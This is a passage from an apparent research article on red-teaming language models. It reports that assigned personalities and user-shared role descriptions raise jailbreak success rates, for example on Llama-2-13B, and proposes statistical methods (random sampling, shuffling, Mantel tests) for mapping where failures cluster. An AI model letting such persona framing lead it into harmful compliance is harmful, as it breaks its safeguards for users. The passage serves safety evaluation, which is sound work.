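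In 18 of the study's 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful than no personality did. This is weak evidence that personalities matter, because chance alone would produce about 17 or 18 such combinations. If all six conditions were equally risky and differed only by chance, the condition without a personality would have the highest success rate only one time in six. The large individual changes are stronger evidence, because a shift of 28 requests out of 50 is far beyond chance.

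Park and colleagues then wrote ten paraphrases of each personality description and tested them on Llama-2-13B, which had a success rate of 14% without a personality.

| Personality trait described | Success rate, original wording | Average success rate, ten paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 38% | 46.8% |
| Neuroticism | 22% | 36.8% |
| Extraversion | 18% | 34.8% |
| Conscientiousness | 14% | 20.0% |
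| Agreeableness | 6% | 18.4% |

The traits kept the same order, and they accounted for about 74% of the variation between paraphrases. The effect therefore depends mostly on the description's meaning, which suggests broad regions of risky contexts rather than a few unlucky wordings. Wording still mattered, since the paraphrases raised the average for every trait.

The same model's success rate also changed by between −10 and +50 percentage points with 15 role descriptions that users had shared online, such as a philosophy tutor or a performance engineer. But the same personality could have a large effect with one attack and none with another, so a tester can't assume that the effect of context on one failure applies to others.

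### A sounder way to map failures

A map can distinguish scattered failures from broad regions if it shows how often prompts fail instead of the worst result. A tester could build one as follows:

1. Define an input distribution for each cell, for example by having a language model write many prompts for it or by sorting real users' prompts into cells.
2. Draw the same number of prompts from each cell at random, without using earlier answers to choose them.
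3. Sample several answers to each prompt and keep all the results, including the safe ones.
4. Calculate each cell's failure rate and, for each failing prompt, the share of its close neighbours that also fail.
5. Repeat the last calculation with several definitions of closeness, such as small edits, paraphrases, similar embeddings and changed contexts.
6. Compare the results with shuffled data.

This need not take more queries than the original maps. A grid of 100 cells, with 30 prompts per cell and five answers per prompt, also takes 15,000 queries. The repeated answers show whether a failure is due to the prompt or to chance, as in the estimates of per-prompt failure probability.

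Shuffling failures among prompts shows what the results would look like if closeness between prompts did not matter. Suppose a tester has 400 requests in five wordings each, and 100 of the 2,000 prompts fail. When one wording fails, the other wordings of the same request fail 40% of the time. The tester reassigns the 100 failures at random among the 2,000 prompts, recalculates this rate, and repeats the process 1,000 times. The shuffled rates would average 5% and mostly lie between 2% and 8%. The observed 40% would therefore be clear evidence that failures extend across wordings, whereas 6% would be consistent with scattered failures.

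Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, used a test of this kind, known as a Mantel test, to compare 11 categories of harmful request. For each pair of categories, they measured how far apart the two were in meaning and how differently the two separated about 80 models by their behaviour. These two sets of distances had a correlation of 0.649. The 55 pairs come from only 11 categories, so they are not independent, and an ordinary significance test would overstate the evidence. The Mantel test avoids this by shuffling the category labels, which preserves the dependence between pairs. The result is about how categories separate models, so it doesn't show that failing prompts cluster within any one model.

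The tester should keep all the answers to each prompt together when shuffling, because otherwise a prompt that fails repeatedly would look like several separate failures. Shuffling across all prompts tests whether failures cluster at all. They may cluster only because a model handles one topic badly, so the tester should also shuffle within each topic, which tests whether similarly worded prompts tend to fail together beyond what their shared topic explains.

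The same method could test the existing maps. If Munshi and colleagues kept the scores of all 15,000 prompts, they could shuffle the scores, keep the worst in each cell and measure the largest block of adjacent failing cells. Repeating this many times would show how large a block arises when failures are scattered and each cell gets as many tries as it did originally. The finished map isn't enough for this, because it contains only the worst-scoring prompt from each cell.

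Random sampling within cells will miss rare failures. If all 30 prompts sampled from a cell pass, the cell's failure rate could still be as high as 10% by the rule of three. A tester can use a quality-diversity search to find rare failures, then write 100 random paraphrases of each failing prompt and sample several answers to each paraphrase. This gives the failure rate around the worst known prompt in every cell.
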